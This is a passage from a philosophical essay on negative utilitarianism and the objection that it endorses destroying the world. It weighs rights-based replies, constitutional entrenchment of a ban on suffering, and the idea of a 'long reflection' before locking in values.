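Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism mainly by showing that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem. A classical utilitarian would have to kill everyone in a suffering-free paradise if slightly happier beings could replace them. A negative utilitarian wouldn't have to, because the replacement would reduce no suffering. This is a fair reply to classical utilitarians, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects both theories.

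Another reply is that negative utilitarians share the world with people who want to live, and are more likely to achieve their main goals by compromising with them. Knutsson also describes a more exotic version. A very large universe probably contains many agents who reason alike. If someone decides to override everybody else's values, his decision is evidence that similar agents with other values will do the same, including in ways he would hate. This version works only under decision theories that let people treat their own choices as evidence about choices they can't influence, and many philosophers reject those theories.

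Moral uncertainty is also a reason not to destroy the world. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that only suffering matters should still hesitate, because if they are wrong, extinction would leave nobody to discover the mistake.

Rights offer a more direct answer to the objection, because a right to life would make even a painless, secret killing wrong. Knutsson and Vinding describe views that combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. Ord points out that Karl Popper, whose remarks Smart was answering, placed minimising suffering alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead changes the theory of value, basing it on needs rather than pleasure and pain so that it no longer implies a duty to end sentient life.

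But anyone who appeals to rights must also respect them when enforcing a ban on suffering. If a person's autonomy matters enough to forbid killing her to prevent suffering from returning, it probably also limits how far guards may search her home or alter her body for the same purpose.

Extinction on Earth might not end suffering. If only humans died out, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* counts the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins as sympathetic to negative utilitarianism. Watkins replied to Smart that life could evolve again, perhaps in a worse form. Animals appeared roughly three billion years after the first microbes, so if only microbes survived, the ageing sun might not leave enough time for complex life to evolve again. If worms survived, there would probably be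 enough time.

There may also be suffering beyond Earth. In *The Pinprick Argument*, Pearce mentions that other parts of the multiverse may contain agony beyond human comprehension. If humans went extinct, they couldn't do anything about suffering on other planets, but they couldn't spread it there either. Knutsson leaves open whether humans would cause more suffering in space than another civilisation would.

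The Center for Reducing Suffering warns that using an ideal state of affairs as a guiding principle can do more harm than good. The warning applies to a permanent paradise as well as to an empty world.

### Entrenched rules that courts can interpret

A society could also make its rule very hard to repeal without making every detail unchangeable. Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law*, begins its list of rights with "Human dignity shall be inviolable." Most amendments need a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament, but an "eternity clause" forbids any that would affect certain core principles, including human dignity and democracy. The drafters had good reason to doubt that requiring a large majority was enough protection, because in 1933 the German parliament had reached the two-thirds majority the constitution then required and given Hitler's government the power to make laws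 on its own.

Judges can decide what an entrenched principle means without changing its wording. In 1977 Germany's constitutional court ruled that a life sentence respects human dignity only if the prisoner has a real chance of release. A court in a painless world could similarly extend an entrenched ban on involuntary suffering to a new kind of mind.

The United Nations convention against torture allows no exceptions, even in war, but a state can leave it with a year's notice. Customary international law would still forbid that state to torture. What counts as torture can also change through interpretation. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that it might in future classify as torture some acts that it had previously treated as less serious. If a ban on suffering were also open to interpretation, judges could correct its flaws, but officials could weaken it, as American government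 lawyers did with the ban on torture.

Entrenchment also cannot stop an army that ignores the courts, but it could still be useful. If it cut the risk of relapse during the century of research from 1 to 0.5 per cent, waiting would be better unless a relapse was more than eight times as bad as the flaw.

### A long reflection

MacAskill would like humanity to make as much moral progress as possible before locking anything in. Overcoming Bias quotes his ideal of a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and can debate what is good. *Long reflection*, an Effective Altruism Forum page, quotes Toby Ord's suggestion that it should last "centuries (or more)". *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes a description that allows for it to last tens of thousands of years.

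At a 1 per cent risk of relapse per century, a painless society would be more likely than not to relapse during 10,000 years of reflection. To reflect that long safely, it would first have to reduce the risk to almost nothing, which might require much of the surveillance it was supposed to be debating. *Long reflection* makes the related point that reducing risk often conflicts with keeping moral options open, so the two may not form separate stages. For example, destroying the last stored pain genes would make a relapse less likely, but it is the kind of irreversible decision that the reflection is meant to postpone.

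*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes Hanson's warning of "a very real possibility" that a regime that prevented irreversible change for centuries "could continue forever". It replies that this would be better than AGI destroying humanity or economic pressure distorting people's values. That reply is less persuasive for a painless society that faces neither danger. Its founders could make the regime's powers expire every 50 years unless voters renewed them, but a regime strong enough to prevent all irreversible change might be strong enough to ignore the deadline.

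A long debate might not improve the rule much either. In *The Pinprick Argument*, Pearce suggests that blissfully happy people may be unable to take negative utilitarianism seriously. If a century of discussion among such people only cut the chance of a flaw from 5 to 4 per cent, waiting would be better only if a relapse were less bad than the flaw. The debate would probably be most useful in the first few decades after abolition, while people who remembered pain could still take part.
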